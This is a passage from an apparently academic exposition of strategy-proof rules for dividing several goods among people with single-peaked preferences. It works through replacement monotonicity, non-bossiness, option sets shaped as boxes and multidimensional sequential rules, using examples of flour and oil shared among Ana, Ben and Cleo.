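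Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. Ana always gets her peak. Ben and Cleo cannot influence the order, and whoever chooses second gets the best bundle available. The rule is also efficient, because any division that hurt nobody would have to give Ana her peak and the second person the best of what remains, which fixes the third person's bundle.

The rule is also non-bossy. Ana can keep her bundle only by reporting the same peak, which leaves the order unchanged. If the second person's bundle stays the same, so does the remainder, and the last person's report does not affect the allocation.

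Thomson (2014) notes in *Non-bossiness* that a rule is bossy if who chooses next depends on the preferences of those who have already chosen. For example, Ben might go second if Ana prefers (6, 2) to (2, 6), and Cleo might go second otherwise. Ana could then take (4, 4) either way and still decide whether Ben or Cleo gets (6, 6). Under the rule above, she can change the order only by taking a different amount of flour.

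Replacement monotonicity holds if the order is fixed. When Ana takes more flour, less remains for Ben and Cleo, so neither can end up with more than before. The condition therefore allows serial dictatorships but excludes some sequential dictatorships.

### What the condition is for

With one good and an efficient rule, Bonifacio also interprets replacement monotonicity as solidarity among the people whose preferences stay the same. Even then, the interpretation needs a qualification, because a change in one person's preferences can turn a shortage into a surplus. Suppose the uniform rule divides 10 kilos of flour among Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose ideal amounts are 4, 1 and 7. They get 4, 1 and 5. If Ana now wants no flour, the division becomes 1.5, 1.5 and 7. Ben's and Cleo's shares both rise, as the condition requires, but Cleo is better off while Ben is worse off, with half a kilo more than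 he wants.

With several goods, solidarity can fail even if every good stays scarce. Suppose the uniform rule divides each of two goods, 12 kilos of flour and 12 litres of oil, and Ben and Cleo both have the peak (8, 8). When Ana's peak is (2, 6), Ben and Cleo each get (5, 4). When her peak is (6, 2), they each get (4, 5). If Ben cares mostly about flour and Cleo mostly about oil, the change hurts Ben and helps Cleo, even though their shares satisfy replacement monotonicity for both goods.

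Replacement monotonicity can prevent a rule from compensating people for a loss. Suppose Ana gets more flour and most of the loss falls on Ben. A planner might want to give Ben some of Cleo's oil in return. Replacement monotonicity rules this out if Ana's share of oil has not changed, however little Cleo cares about oil.

Bonifacio accepts that the condition is strong and that its economic meaning is unclear when there are several goods. The main reason to use it is technical, since strategy-proof rules for many people can be very complicated and the condition restricts them enough to make them tractable. It also adds no restriction when there are only two people, so it is a natural way to extend two-person results to larger groups. Bonifacio uses it for this purpose and defends it only as a provisional assumption.

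This is a reasonable defence of a theorem, but a weak argument for requiring the condition in practice. The condition excludes the order-switching rule, under which Ben loses everything because Ana took a little more than half of the flour, an outcome a cooperative would find hard to justify. But it also excludes gentler rules, such as the one that compensates Ben. Bonifacio leaves open whether non-bossiness would be enough for the main uniqueness result, and Morimoto and colleagues leave open whether their own characterisation of the uniform rule needs non-bossiness at all.

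### The debate over non-bossiness

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness in 1981, and many later papers treat it as obviously desirable, but Thomson disagrees. People in these models care only about their own bundles, so none of them enjoys ordering others about, which is the behavior the name suggests non-bossiness guards against. Bossiness also brings no material advantage in the Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein rule, because the person who decides who gets everything always gets nothing.

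A more serious argument is that bossiness encourages collusion. If Cleo can improve Ben's bundle by lying, without changing her own, Ben has a reason to pay her to lie. Papai (1996) therefore treats bossiness as an indirect form of manipulation. Thomson adds that the deal is especially safe under a strategy-proof rule, because Ben can report honestly and Cleo's lie doesn't change her own bundle.

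But anyone worried about such deals should also worry about two people lying together. Strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together rule out joint lies that help at least one member of a group and hurt none, both in exchange economies with classical preferences and when there is one good and preferences are single-peaked. They don't rule out such lies when there are several goods and people have an ideal amount of each.

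In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both want all 10 units of each good, but Ana cares more about flour and Ben about oil. If they are honest, the uniform rule, applied to each good, gives each of them (5, 5). If Ana claims the peak (10, 4) and Ben claims (4, 10), they get (6, 4) and (4, 6). Both prefer this result, because their joint lie has the effect of trading one unit of Ben's flour for one unit of Ana's oil. Yet the rule is strategy-proof, and with two people it is automatically non-bossy.

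Fairness does not justify non-bossiness any better, since dictatorships are non-bossy. Thomson also considers continuity, because under the Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein rule a tiny change in one person's preferences can move the whole supply from one person to another. Non-bossiness does not prevent such jumps, since under the order-switching rule Ben can lose everything if Ana takes a gram more than half of the flour.

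Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein appealed to simplicity, arguing that the outcome of a bossy rule cannot depend only on the rates at which people would trade small amounts at the bundles they receive. Many familiar rules, including competitive markets, are simple in this sense. Thomson gives a counterexample, a market that is simple in the same sense but bossy.

Ana, Ben and Cleo each start with 5 kilos of flour and 5 litres of oil, written (5, 5). At any price from 1 to 2 kilos of flour per litre of oil, Ben wants to sell exactly 2 litres and Cleo wants to buy exactly 2. Ana is content to keep (5, 5) at only one price. If that price is 1, Ana keeps (5, 5), Ben ends with (7, 3) and Cleo ends with (3, 7). If Ana's preferences change so that the price is 2, she still keeps (5, 5), but Ben ends with (9, 3) and Cleo with (1, 7).

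Thomson uses examples like this to argue that bossiness is sometimes reasonable. A change in one person's preferences can affect how scarce the goods are, which may justify changing other people's bundles but not that person's. Non-bossiness would also rule out William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The runner-up's bid affects what the winner pays, although the runner-up gets nothing and pays nothing. Yet the auction is strategy-proof, partly because the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's bid.

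Thomson still sees two uses for non-bossiness. Many stronger conditions imply it, so a rule that violates it fails all of them. It can also help researchers first characterise a family of rules, and later work may prove the same result without it. Researchers can also directly require the property they want. In *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, Tierney (2021) does this for simplicity by requiring that messages of limited length contain enough information to carry out the rule. Tierney also keeps a weakened form of non-bossiness, but as a fairness condition.

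### Maskin monotonicity and strategy-proofness

Maskin monotonicity comes from the theory of Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. According to *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982), Maskin proved in 1977 that a planner can design a game whose Nash equilibria produce the outcomes a rule prescribes if the rule satisfies this monotonicity condition and another that limits vetoes.

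Suppose a division is an equilibrium outcome of such a game, and preferences change, but no agent comes to prefer a bundle that they previously liked no more than their own. Nobody has gained a reason to act differently, so the division is still an equilibrium outcome and the rule must still select it. The game therefore requires the condition. In symbols, let $L(R_i, x_i)$ be the set of bundles that agent $i$ likes no more than $x_i$. If $f(R) = x$ and $L(R_i, x_i) \subseteq L(R'_i, x_i)$ for every agent $i$, then $f(R') = x$.

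Muller and Satterthwaite (1977) proved that Maskin monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness when everyone shares a single outcome and all strict rankings are admissible. Klaus and Bochet (2011), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, study the case where people receive separate bundles. They use a weaker condition, unilateral monotonicity, which considers changes in only one person's preferences and requires only that person's bundle to stay the same.

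Strategy-proofness almost implies this weaker condition. Suppose Ana gets $x$, her preferences change without lowering $x$ in her ranking, and she then gets a different bundle $y$. Before the change, she must have liked $x$ at least as much as $y$, since otherwise she could have gained by reporting her new preferences. She still does, because $x$ has not fallen in her ranking. She must also now like $y$ at least as much as $x$, since otherwise she could gain by reporting her old preferences. So she must now be indifferent between the two bundles.

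Ties can cause monotonicity to fail. Suppose Ana and Ben must divide 12 hours of shop work. Ana gets either 3 or 7 hours, whichever she prefers, and Ben does the rest. If she is indifferent, she gets 3 hours when her ideal is at most 5 and 7 hours otherwise. This rule is strategy-proof. But if her ideal moves from 4 to 6 while she remains indifferent between 3 and 7, her share jumps from 3 to 7, even though the amounts she likes no more than she likes 3 hours are the same as before.

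The proof of same-sidedness kept Ana's bundle the same by choosing a new preference that excludes such ties. To keep everyone else's bundle the same, the rule must also be non-bossy. Klaus and Bochet illustrate this with a two-good rule that always gives one person the same bundle. Suppose that person is Ana, who gets (4, 4) out of (10, 10). Ben gets the remaining (6, 6) if Ana gives flour and oil equal weight, and Cleo gets it otherwise. Nobody's report affects their own bundle, so the rule is strategy-proof. But if Ana's peak stays at (4, 4) and her weights change from equal to unequal, her bundle is still her favourite while (6, 6) passes from Ben to Cleo. The rule therefore satisfies unilateral monotonicity but not Maskin monotonicity. If a rule is non-bossy, unilateral monotonicity implies Maskin monotonicity, because people's preferences can be changed one at a time while the whole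 division stays fixed at each step.

The converse, that unilateral monotonicity implies strategy-proofness, requires a rich enough class of preferences. Suppose Ana gets $x$ by telling the truth and could get a better bundle $y$ by lying. Klaus and Bochet introduce a third preference that ranks $y$ first and keeps every bundle she truly ranks no higher than $x$ no higher than $x$. Switching from the lie to this preference does not lower $y$, so she must still get $y$. Switching from the truth to it does not lower $x$, so she must still get $x$. The rule cannot give her both bundles for the same report, so no such lie exists.

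With one good and single-peaked preferences, the third preference always exists, but with several goods it may not be multidimensional single-peaked. Let Ana's peak be (5, 5) and her loss be the sum of the squared distances from it. She prefers (5, 7) to (8, 5), and (8, 5) to (8, 7). The third preference would have to put (5, 7) first and rank (8, 7) no higher than (8, 5). But (8, 7) lies between (5, 7) and (8, 5), so every multidimensional single-peaked preference with the peak (5, 7) ranks it above (8, 5). For these preferences, Klaus and Bochet's argument therefore does not show that Maskin monotonicity can replace strategy-proofness.

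Replacement monotonicity implies neither strategy-proofness nor Maskin monotonicity. The proportional rule satisfies replacement monotonicity for every good, because a larger claim raises one person's share and lowers everybody else's, but people can gain by exaggerating their claims. The rule also violates Maskin monotonicity. Suppose it divides 12 hours of work among Ana, whose ideal is 2 hours, and two others, whose ideals are 5 and 8. Ana gets 1.6 hours. If 1.6 hours then becomes her ideal, the rule cuts her share to about 1.3.

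## Why only the ideal amounts can matter

A preference over bundles contains much more than a peak. If Ana wants 8 kilos of flour and 8 litres of oil, she may mind a missing kilo of flour far more than a missing litre of oil, or the other way round. A rule could ask her about this and use the answer. Bonifacio's theorem shows that a large class of rules cannot: **every strategy-proof, unanimous and replacement monotonic rule is own-peak-only.** In symbols, for every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every report $R'_i$,

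$$p(R'_i) = p(R_i) \;\Rightarrow\; f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f_i(R).$$

With one good, this followed because two different shares on the same side of Ana's peak are never equally far from it, so she would always report whichever preference got her closer. That argument fails with two goods. Suppose a rule gives Ana (5, 3) if she cares mostly about flour and (3, 5) if she cares mostly about oil. Neither bundle lies between the other and her peak of (8, 8). She gets the bundle she prefers in each case, so she has no reason to lie. If such a rule is impossible, the reason must involve the other people.

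The proof repeatedly uses the lemma mentioned earlier about the range of admissible preferences, which Anno takes from Amorós. Some preference with peak $p$ ranks $y$ above $x$ unless $x$ lies between $p$ and $y$. If $x$ does not lie between them, it fails to do so in at least one good. If $y$ is closer than $x$ to the ideal amount of that good, a preference that gives the good enough weight ranks $y$ higher. Otherwise $x$ and $y$ are on opposite sides of the ideal amount, and a preference that penalizes errors on $x$'s side much more than errors on $y$'s side ranks $y$ higher.

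### Moving peaks to what people receive

A person is *settled* if they receive exactly their peak. As in the first step of the proof of same-sidedness, we can settle anyone without changing the division. If Ben receives (3, 5), we replace his preference with one whose peak is (3, 5). Strategy-proofness keeps his bundle the same, and non-bossiness keeps everyone else's the same. We can then do this for Cleo and as many others as we like.

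Replacement monotonicity implies non-bossiness, so this works for every rule the theorem covers. Since these rules are also unanimous, they are same-sided, which the next step uses.

### When a share does not react

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 10 kilos of flour and 10 litres of oil, and everyone except Ana is settled. Ana's peak is (3, 7), but she receives (5, 4), which is 2 kilos too much flour and 3 litres too little oil. Ben receives (3, 2) and Cleo receives (2, 4).

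If Ana changes her report and her new ideal amount of flour is 5 kilos or less, the ideal amounts of flour add up to at most 10. Same-sidedness then requires that Ben get at least 3 kilos, Cleo at least 2 and Ana at least her new ideal amount. This leaves at most 5 kilos for Ana. If her new ideal is more than 5 kilos, the same reasoning in reverse shows that she gets at least 5 and at most her new ideal. The same is true of the oil. So whatever Ana reports, her new share of each good lies between her new ideal amount and her old share.

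If she reports a different preference with the same peak, her new bundle therefore lies in the rectangle between (3, 7) and (5, 4). Every other bundle in that rectangle is better for her than (5, 4), so if she got one of them, she would have gained by lying. **As long as everyone else is settled, a change that leaves Ana's peak where it is leaves her bundle where it is.**

Next, suppose her peak changes too. Her ideal amount of oil can be anything, but her ideal amount of flour is still at most 5 kilos. She must still get exactly 5 kilos of flour. Suppose instead that she got a bundle $y$ with less flour. Her original ideal amount of flour was also below 5 kilos, so (5, 4) does not lie between her original peak, (3, 7), and $y$. Some preference with that peak therefore ranks $y$ above (5, 4). By the previous paragraph, a person with that preference would get (5, 4) by telling the truth, so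 they would gain by making the report that leads to $y$. This contradicts strategy-proofness.

In general, if everyone else's reports are fixed and Ana gets more of a good than she wants, her share of it stays the same as long as her new ideal amount is no larger than that share. If she gets less than she wants, her share stays the same as long as her new ideal amount is no smaller than that share. Both results hold whatever she reports about other goods.

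### Two preferences with the same peak

We now drop the assumption that the others are settled. Suppose that when Ana switches to a different preference with the same peak, the division changes from $x$ to $y$. We can rule this out by induction on the number of people other than Ana who are unsettled. If there are none, the previous step shows that the division doesn't change.

Suppose the result holds whenever fewer people are unsettled than now, and let Ben be one of the unsettled people. The following four profiles differ only in Ben's report.

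| Ana's report | Ben's report | Division |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | $x$ |
| original | settled at his bundle in $x$ | $x$ |
| new, same peak | settled at his bundle in $x$ | $x$ |
| new, same peak | original | $y$ |

The second row leads to $x$ because settling Ben does not change the division. The third row also leads to $x$, because settling Ben leaves fewer people unsettled.

The last row differs from the first only in Ana's report and from the third only in Ben's. Suppose Ana has more flour in $y$ than in $x$. By replacement monotonicity, applied to the first and last rows, nobody else has more flour in $y$. Since Ben does not have more, the same property applied to the third and last rows implies that nobody other than Ben has less. So Cleo and all the others have the same amount of flour in both divisions. The same argument works if Ana has less flour, and it applies to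 every good, so $x$ and $y$ can differ only by transfers between Ana and Ben.

If Cleo is also unsettled, the same argument works with her in Ben's place, so only Ana and Cleo can have different bundles in $x$ and $y$. But we have just shown that Cleo's bundle is the same in both, so Ana's is too, and the division has not changed.

In the remaining case, Ben is the only other unsettled person. Suppose Cleo is settled at (2, 2), and Ana and Ben both have the peak (8, 8).

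| | Division $x$ | Division $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Ben | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Cleo | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Consider a profile where Ana and Ben both have the peak (3, 5), which is Ana's bundle in $y$ and Ben's bundle in $x$. Cleo's report stays the same. There are two ways to reach this profile.

Starting from $x$, settle Ben at (3, 5), then change Ana's peak to (3, 5). She had 3 litres of oil and wanted 8. She now wants 5, which is still more than her share, and everyone else was settled, so she still gets 3 litres. Starting from $y$, settle Ana at (3, 5), then change Ben's peak to (3, 5). He also had 3 litres and wanted 8, so by the same reasoning he still gets 3.

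The ideal amounts of oil at this profile add up to 12 litres, which is more than the 10 available, so same-sidedness gives Cleo at most 2. The three together then get at most 8 litres, which leaves at least 2 litres over. But a rule must hand out the whole supply, so no rule can produce both $x$ and $y$.

The same argument works for any numbers. Suppose Ana gets different amounts of a scarce good in the two divisions. Her new ideal amount is the larger of her two shares, and Ben's is the larger of his. Each of them gets only the smaller of their two shares, and the others get no more than before, so some of the good is left over. If there is too much of the good, the new ideal amounts are the smaller shares instead, and the rule would have to hand out more than there is.

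### Where replacement monotonicity is needed

The proof would work for any strategy-proof, unanimous and non-bossy rule, except for the claim that Ana's change of report cannot affect Cleo. Non-bossiness doesn't support this claim, because it applies only if Ana's whole bundle stays the same, and here we assume it changes. Without replacement monotonicity, Ana's switch might shift oil from Cleo to Ben, and the final count of litres would not have to fall short.

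With two people, strategy-proofness and unanimity are enough, because there is no third person whose share could change. With more people, Morimoto and colleagues use non-bossiness to reach the same conclusion, but only at profiles where the ideal amounts of every good except one add up exactly to the supply. Same-sidedness then gives everyone their ideal amount of each of those other goods. If only flour is out of balance, Ana's two bundles can differ only in flour, and the argument for one good applies. Replacement monotonicity allows the proof to handle several unbalanced goods at once.

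Bonifacio's own proof takes a slightly different route and contains a gap at this point. Bonifacio also shows that a bystander's share stays the same, but then infers that the person who changed their report must have kept their share too. Replacement monotonicity supports only the reverse inference, from the reporter's share to the bystander's. In the table above, for example, Cleo has (2, 2) in both divisions, while Ana's and Ben's bundles differ between the two. The theorem is still true, since the argument given here does not use that inference.

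Neither strategy-proofness nor unanimity can be dropped. Anno's rule that usually gives Ana and Ben half of everything each, but sometimes gives Ana the whole supply, is strategy-proof and, with two people, automatically replacement monotonic. It is not unanimous, and it responds to trade-offs. Suppose both want all of the flour and none of the oil. Each gets half if they weigh the goods equally, but Ana gets everything if she cares mostly about flour and Ben cares mostly about avoiding oil. The split-priority rule with an extra round of trade is unanimous and replacement monotonic for two people. It also responds to trade-offs, but it is not strategy-proof.

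Replacement monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for each person's bundle to depend on their own preference only through their peak. Under one rule, for example, Ana takes her peak, and her amount of flour determines whether Ben or Cleo chooses next. This rule violates replacement monotonicity but still has that property.

### From one person's bundle to the whole division

Own-peak-onliness concerns only the bundle of the person whose preference changes, so Ana's trade-offs could still affect what Ben and Cleo get. This happens under the rule that always gives Ana (4, 4) and uses her weights to decide who gets the rest, even though nobody's bundle depends on their own preference.

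Non-bossiness excludes this. If two profiles have the same peaks, we can get from one to the other by changing one person's preferences at a time. When Ana's preferences change, own-peak-onliness keeps her bundle the same, and non-bossiness then keeps everyone else's the same. The same holds for Ben, Cleo and the rest, so the division is the same at both profiles. **A non-bossy, own-peak-only rule is peaks-only**, as Morimoto and colleagues note. Every rule covered by the theorem is non-bossy, so the planner needs only one number per person for each good.

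### Why the option set is a box

Suppose Ana starts with (5, 5) and can trade flour for oil one for one. Her option set is a line segment that includes (6, 4) and (7, 3). If her peak is (8, 8) and she weighs both goods equally, she wants (5, 5). If her loss is instead four times the squared shortfall of flour plus the squared shortfall of oil, she wants (6.8, 3.2). A strategy-proof rule has to give her the bundle she wants most from this set, so her bundle depends on more than her peak. An own-peak-only rule therefore cannot offer her this set.

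Anno proved that only one shape is possible. **If a rule is strategy-proof and own-peak-only, every option set is a box**, that is, a product of intervals:

$$O_i(R_{-i}) = [a_{i1}, b_{i1}] \times \dots \times [a_{im}, b_{im}].$$

With two goods, this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, though it may be just a line or a single point. The result holds for any number of people and requires neither unanimity nor replacement monotonicity. Bonifacio uses the version published by Anno and Sasaki.

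Anno's proof shows that the set has no gaps and then that it contains all its corners. For an alternative, direct argument, let $c$ be the bundle Ana gets when her peak is $p$, and let $y$ be any other bundle in her option set. Then $c$ must lie between $p$ and $y$. Otherwise, some preference with peak $p$ would rank $y$ above $c$. If Ana had that preference, she would still get $c$, so she could gain by lying.

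So $c$ lies between $p$ and every bundle in the option set. Suppose one of these bundles contains 3 kilos of flour, another contains 5, and Ana wants 4. Her share must be between 4 and 3, and also between 4 and 5, so it is exactly 4. If some bundles in the set also contain 3 and 4 litres of oil, and she wants 3.5 litres, she gets exactly 3.5 for the same reason. Every combination of 3 to 5 kilos of flour and 3 to 4 litres of oil is therefore available, whether or not any of these bundles combines little flour with little oil, or much with much.

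A box always contains one bundle that is best for everyone with a given peak. It has the available amount of each good that is closest to the ideal, and it lies between the peak and every other bundle in the box. Ana therefore gets

$$f_{i\ell}(R) = \text{median}\,\{\,a_{i\ell}(R_{-i}),\; b_{i\ell}(R_{-i}),\; p_\ell(R_i)\,\}$$

of each good $\ell$. This is the median formula for one good, with separate bounds for each good.

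In the earlier step about shares that do not react, the formula also lets us drop the assumption that the others are settled. If Ana has more flour than she wants, she must be at her lower bound, and she stays there whenever her new ideal is no higher than that bound.

The bounds depend on the other people's reports, and nothing so far prevents the bounds for flour from depending on what others report about oil. Under the order-switching rule, Ana's ideal amount of flour determines whether Ben chooses second or last, which affects how much oil he can get.

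### The bounds in a worked case

Anno gives explicit bounds for the uniform rule with two people. In the example with 10 kilos of flour and 6 litres of oil, Ana's share of each good can be anything between half of the supply and what would remain if Ben got his ideal amount. Half is the lower bound if Ben wants less than half of the supply, and the upper bound if he wants more.

Suppose Ben's peak is (7, 2). He would leave 3 kilos of flour, so Ana can get from 3 to 5 kilos. He would leave 4 litres of oil, so she can get from 3 to 4 litres. Her option set is the rectangle $[3, 5] \times [3, 4]$.

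| Ana's peak | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (7, 3) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (7, 2) |
| (4, 5) | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| (8, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| (10, 6) | (5, 4) | (5, 2) |

In the second row, the two peaks exactly use up the supply and both people get what they want. Under a unanimous rule for two people, Ana's option set must always contain the bundle left over when Ben gets his peak, because she might want exactly that bundle.

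Smaller boxes violate this requirement. Anno describes a family of rules that lie between equal division and the uniform rule. They work like the uniform rule, except that nobody's share of a good can differ from half by more than a fixed amount. If the limits are 1 kilo and half a litre, Ana's option set shrinks to $[4, 5] \times [3, 3.5]$. If her peak is (3, 4), she gets (4, 3.5), although Ben would also prefer her to get (3, 4). This rule is strategy-proof and own-peak-only, but not unanimous.

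The first and last rows of the table show how to find an option set without a formula for the bounds. If Ana asks for nothing, she gets the lower bound for every good, and if she asks for everything, she gets the upper bound. Suppose Cleo joins with a peak of (2, 3), and Ben's peak is (5, 1). Under the uniform rule, Ana gets (2.5, 1.5) if she asks for nothing and (4, 2.5) if she asks for everything. Her option set is therefore $[2.5, 4] \times [1.5, 2.5]$. If her peak is (7, 2), she gets (4, 2).

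### Easy to use, blind to trade-offs

These rules require little from the people who use them. Ana does not have to work out how many litres of oil a kilo of flour is worth to her, which she may not know, and leaving it out of her report can't make her worse off. The rules are also easy to audit. With the others' reports fixed, an auditor can find Ana's option set from two trial reports, and then check that every other report gives her the point in that set closest to her stated peak. If everyone's bundle always passes this test, the rule is strategy-proof.

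However, not every kind of simplicity carries over from one good to several. Arribillaga and colleagues showed that, with one good, every sequential rule has a procedure in which honesty is obviously best. Suppose a planner runs such a procedure for flour and then another for oil. When Ana decides whether to ask for more flour, the worst outcome of honesty includes a bad amount of oil later. She may prefer the best outcome of a lie, which includes exactly the oil she wants, even if it gives her less flour. Honesty is still her best policy, but it is no longer obviously best in this procedure.

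The more serious drawback is lost efficiency. Suppose Ana and Ben again both want all 10 units of each good, but Ana's loss is now $w$ times her squared shortfall of flour plus her squared shortfall of oil, while Ben's loss has the weight $w$ on oil instead. The uniform rule gives each of them (5, 5) whatever $w$ is. The table compares their losses under this rule with their losses if they then swapped equal amounts of oil and flour until neither wanted to continue.

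| $w$ | Loss of each at (5, 5) | Loss of each after the best swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 125 | 80 |
| 9 | 250 | 90 |
| 99 | 2,500 | 99 |

The rule does no harm if Ana and Ben weigh the goods equally, but otherwise their losses can be any number of times larger than necessary. A different rule might give Ana all the flour and Ben all the oil whenever both want everything, which would suit them very well when $w$ is large. But a peaks-only rule would have to choose the same division if their tastes were reversed, giving each all of the good they cared less about.

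A peaks-only rule divides the goods using only people's ideal amounts, or peaks. When everyone always wants more of every good, all the peaks are the same, so the rule gives the same division however people's preferences differ in other ways.

The planner cannot fix this by also asking people about their trade-offs. By the theorem, any rule that lets a person's answer change their own bundle violates strategy-proofness, unanimity or replacement monotonicity. Ignoring trade-offs therefore follows from these three conditions and doesn't need to be assumed separately.

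The conclusion also depends on the planner knowing little about preferences in advance, because the proof requires that people with the same peak can weigh the goods in very different ways. If the planner knew that everyone's loss was the sum of the squared distances from their ideal amounts, each peak would belong to only one preference, and own-peak-onliness would hold trivially. It would also not require option sets to be boxes. If Ana were offered the line of one-for-one trades, she would always want the point closest to her peak, and the planner could find that point from her ideal amounts alone.

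## Rules that divide each good separately

Any rule that is strategy-proof, unanimous and replacement monotonic divides each good using only the ideal amounts of that good. The bounds on Ana's share of flour therefore cannot depend on what Ben reports about oil.

### Building a rule good by good

With one good, a sequential rule starts from a reference division and corrects it towards the ideal amounts. Bonifacio defines a *multidimensional sequential rule* as a collection of such rules, one for each good. If $g^\ell$ is the sequential rule for good $\ell$, agent $i$ receives

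$$f_{i\ell}(R) = g^\ell_i\big(p_\ell(R_1), \dots, p_\ell(R_n)\big)$$

of that good.

The one-good rules can differ from each other. Suppose the cooperative has 12 kilos of flour and 9 litres of oil. Ana has a long-standing claim to half the flour, so the rule for flour starts from (6, 3, 3). Nobody has a special claim to the oil, so the rule for oil starts from (3, 3, 3). Both rules split corrections equally.

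| | Peak | Bundle received |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (5, 1) | (5, 2.5) |
| Ben | (5, 2) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| Cleo | (8, 4) | (3.5, 4) |

The flour is scarce, but Ana gets all she wants because of her claim. There is too much oil, so Ana and Ben each get more than they want. If Ana's ideal amount of oil rises from 1 litre to 9, the oil becomes scarce and its division changes to (3.5, 2, 3.5), but everyone's share of flour stays the same.

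The rules in this class can distribute the goods very differently. If Ana has first choice of every good, she is a dictator. If she has first choice of flour and Ben has first choice of oil, the result is the split-priority rule. The class also includes the uniform rule.

Bonifacio proves that all these rules are strategy-proof, same-sided (and so unanimous) and replacement monotonic. The last two properties concern one good at a time, so they carry over from the one-good rules. Strategy-proofness is harder to prove, because Cleo could lie about both goods at once.

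Cleo wants 8 kilos of flour and gets 3.5, and she can't get closer to 8 by lying. If she claims any other amount above 3.5, her share stays the same. If she claims less than 3.5 and the flour is still scarce, she gets no more than she claims. If she claims so little that there is a surplus, she may have to take more than she claims, but Ana and Ben would each get at least the 5 kilos they want, leaving her at most 2.

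The same is true of any good that Cleo gets too much or too little of, and she cannot improve on a good if she already gets her ideal amount of it. The bundle she gets by being honest therefore lies between her peak and any bundle she could get by lying about one or more goods. Multidimensional single-peakedness implies that she prefers the honest bundle to any of these.

This argument holds even if Cleo's ranking of different amounts of flour depends on how much oil she has. Her ideal is always 8 kilos, but she might prefer 6 kilos to 10 when she has a lot of oil and 10 to 6 when she has little. If a rule offered only 6 or 10, her choice would depend on her oil. A sequential rule that offers 6 and 10 also offers every amount in between, so she can choose 8 however much oil she gets.

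### Why there are no others

**A rule is strategy-proof, unanimous and replacement monotonic exactly when it is a multidimensional sequential rule.** Bonifacio states only that the sequential rules have these properties. The converse follows from the lemmas in the same paper and Barberà, Jackson and Neme's theorem for one good.

Any rule with the three properties is own-peak-only and same-sided, and the median formula applies to it. The rest of the argument is about one good, say oil.

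1. Suppose Ana changes her report but keeps the same ideal amount of oil. By the median formula, her share of oil depends only on that ideal amount and on two bounds set by the others' reports. None of these has changed, so her share of oil hasn't either.
2. By replacement monotonicity, if Ana's share of oil is unchanged, so is everyone else's.
3. Any two profiles with the same ideal amounts of oil are connected by a series of such changes, one person at a time. The division of oil is therefore the same at both. It depends only on the ideal amounts of oil, which means that there is a separate one-good rule for oil.
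4. This one-good rule is strategy-proof. Ana gets the amount closest to her ideal within an interval, and by the third step, the interval depends only on the others' ideal amounts of oil. The closest amount is the best one in the interval under any single-peaked preference.
5. It is replacement monotonic, because any change in Ana's ideal amount of oil is also a change in her report to the original rule.
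6. It is efficient. The original rule is same-sided, which is a condition on each good by itself, and with one good same-sidedness is equivalent to efficiency.
7. By Barberà, Jackson and Neme's theorem, a one-good rule with these properties is sequential.

The same steps apply to flour and to every other good, so the original rule is a multidimensional sequential rule.

The second step fails for the order-switching rule, under which Ana's share of flour affects how Ben and Cleo divide the oil. The median formula prevents Ana's wishes about flour from affecting her own share of oil, but only replacement monotonicity prevents those wishes from affecting other people's shares of oil.

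Under the theorem, the cooperative can decide in advance that Ana has priority for flour and Ben for oil. But it cannot give priority for oil to whoever gets the least flour, even if that might seem fair, because the division of the oil would then depend on reports about flour.

### Division between two people as a vote

Every two-person rule is replacement monotonic, so with two people every strategy-proof and unanimous rule divides each good separately. These rules also have a simple formula. Let $s$ be Ana's share of the flour when both people want all of it, and let $e$ be her share when neither wants any. If Ana's ideal amount is $p$, and Ben would leave her $q$ after taking his own ideal amount, she gets

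$$\begin{cases} \text{median}\{p, q, s\} & \text{if } p \ge q, \\ \text{median}\{p, q, e\} & \text{if } p \le q. \end{cases}$$

The flour is scarce when $p$ is larger than $q$ and in excess when $p$ is smaller. A planner can choose any values of $s$ and $e$ between zero and the supply, so dividing two goods between two people requires choosing just four numbers. Here are some possible choices for 10 kilos of flour.

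| Rule for flour | $s$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 5 | 5 |
| Ana chooses first | 10 | 0 |
| Ben chooses first | 0 | 10 |
| Ana has a claim to 6 kilos | 6 | 6 |

A division between two people can be treated as a vote. For the flour, they vote on a point between 0 and 10, where Ana favours $p$ and Ben favours $q$. With flour and oil, they vote on a point in a rectangle. Their peaks exactly use up the supply when they favour the same point, so unanimity requires only that they get any point they both favour.

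Border and Jordan (1983), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters*, study votes with any number of voters and dimensions, such as a town's vote on the sizes of a park and a library that everybody will share. They assume that preferences are separable, so how a voter ranks two park sizes does not depend on the size of the library. They prove that a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity depends only on the voters' ideal points and splits into a separate rule for each dimension, so nobody's opinion about the library can affect the park.

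The working-paper version, Border and Jordan (1981), proves this even for a small class of preferences, in which each voter's loss is a weighted sum of squared distances from the ideal point. It also explains the numbers $s$ and $e$. A rule may choose a point that is no voter's ideal, as if an imaginary voter had asked for it. Border and Jordan call these points phantom voters. In one dimension, each phantom corresponds to a different group of real voters whose ideal points lie below it, so $n$ voters allow at most $2^n$ phantoms. Unanimity excludes the phantoms that have all the voters on one side. With two voters, this leaves at most two phantoms, $s$ and $e$. One can win only when Ben's ideal point is below it and Ana's is above, and the other only in the reverse case.

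This result depends heavily on separability. Border and Jordan also considered quadratic preferences in which the dimensions interact, so that a voter who has to accept a small library might want a larger park. Even if the planner knows that these interactions are small, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial. When two people divide goods, avoiding dictatorship may likewise depend on excluding preferences like those of the baker, whose ideal amount of flour depends on how much oil is available.

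### What changes with a third person

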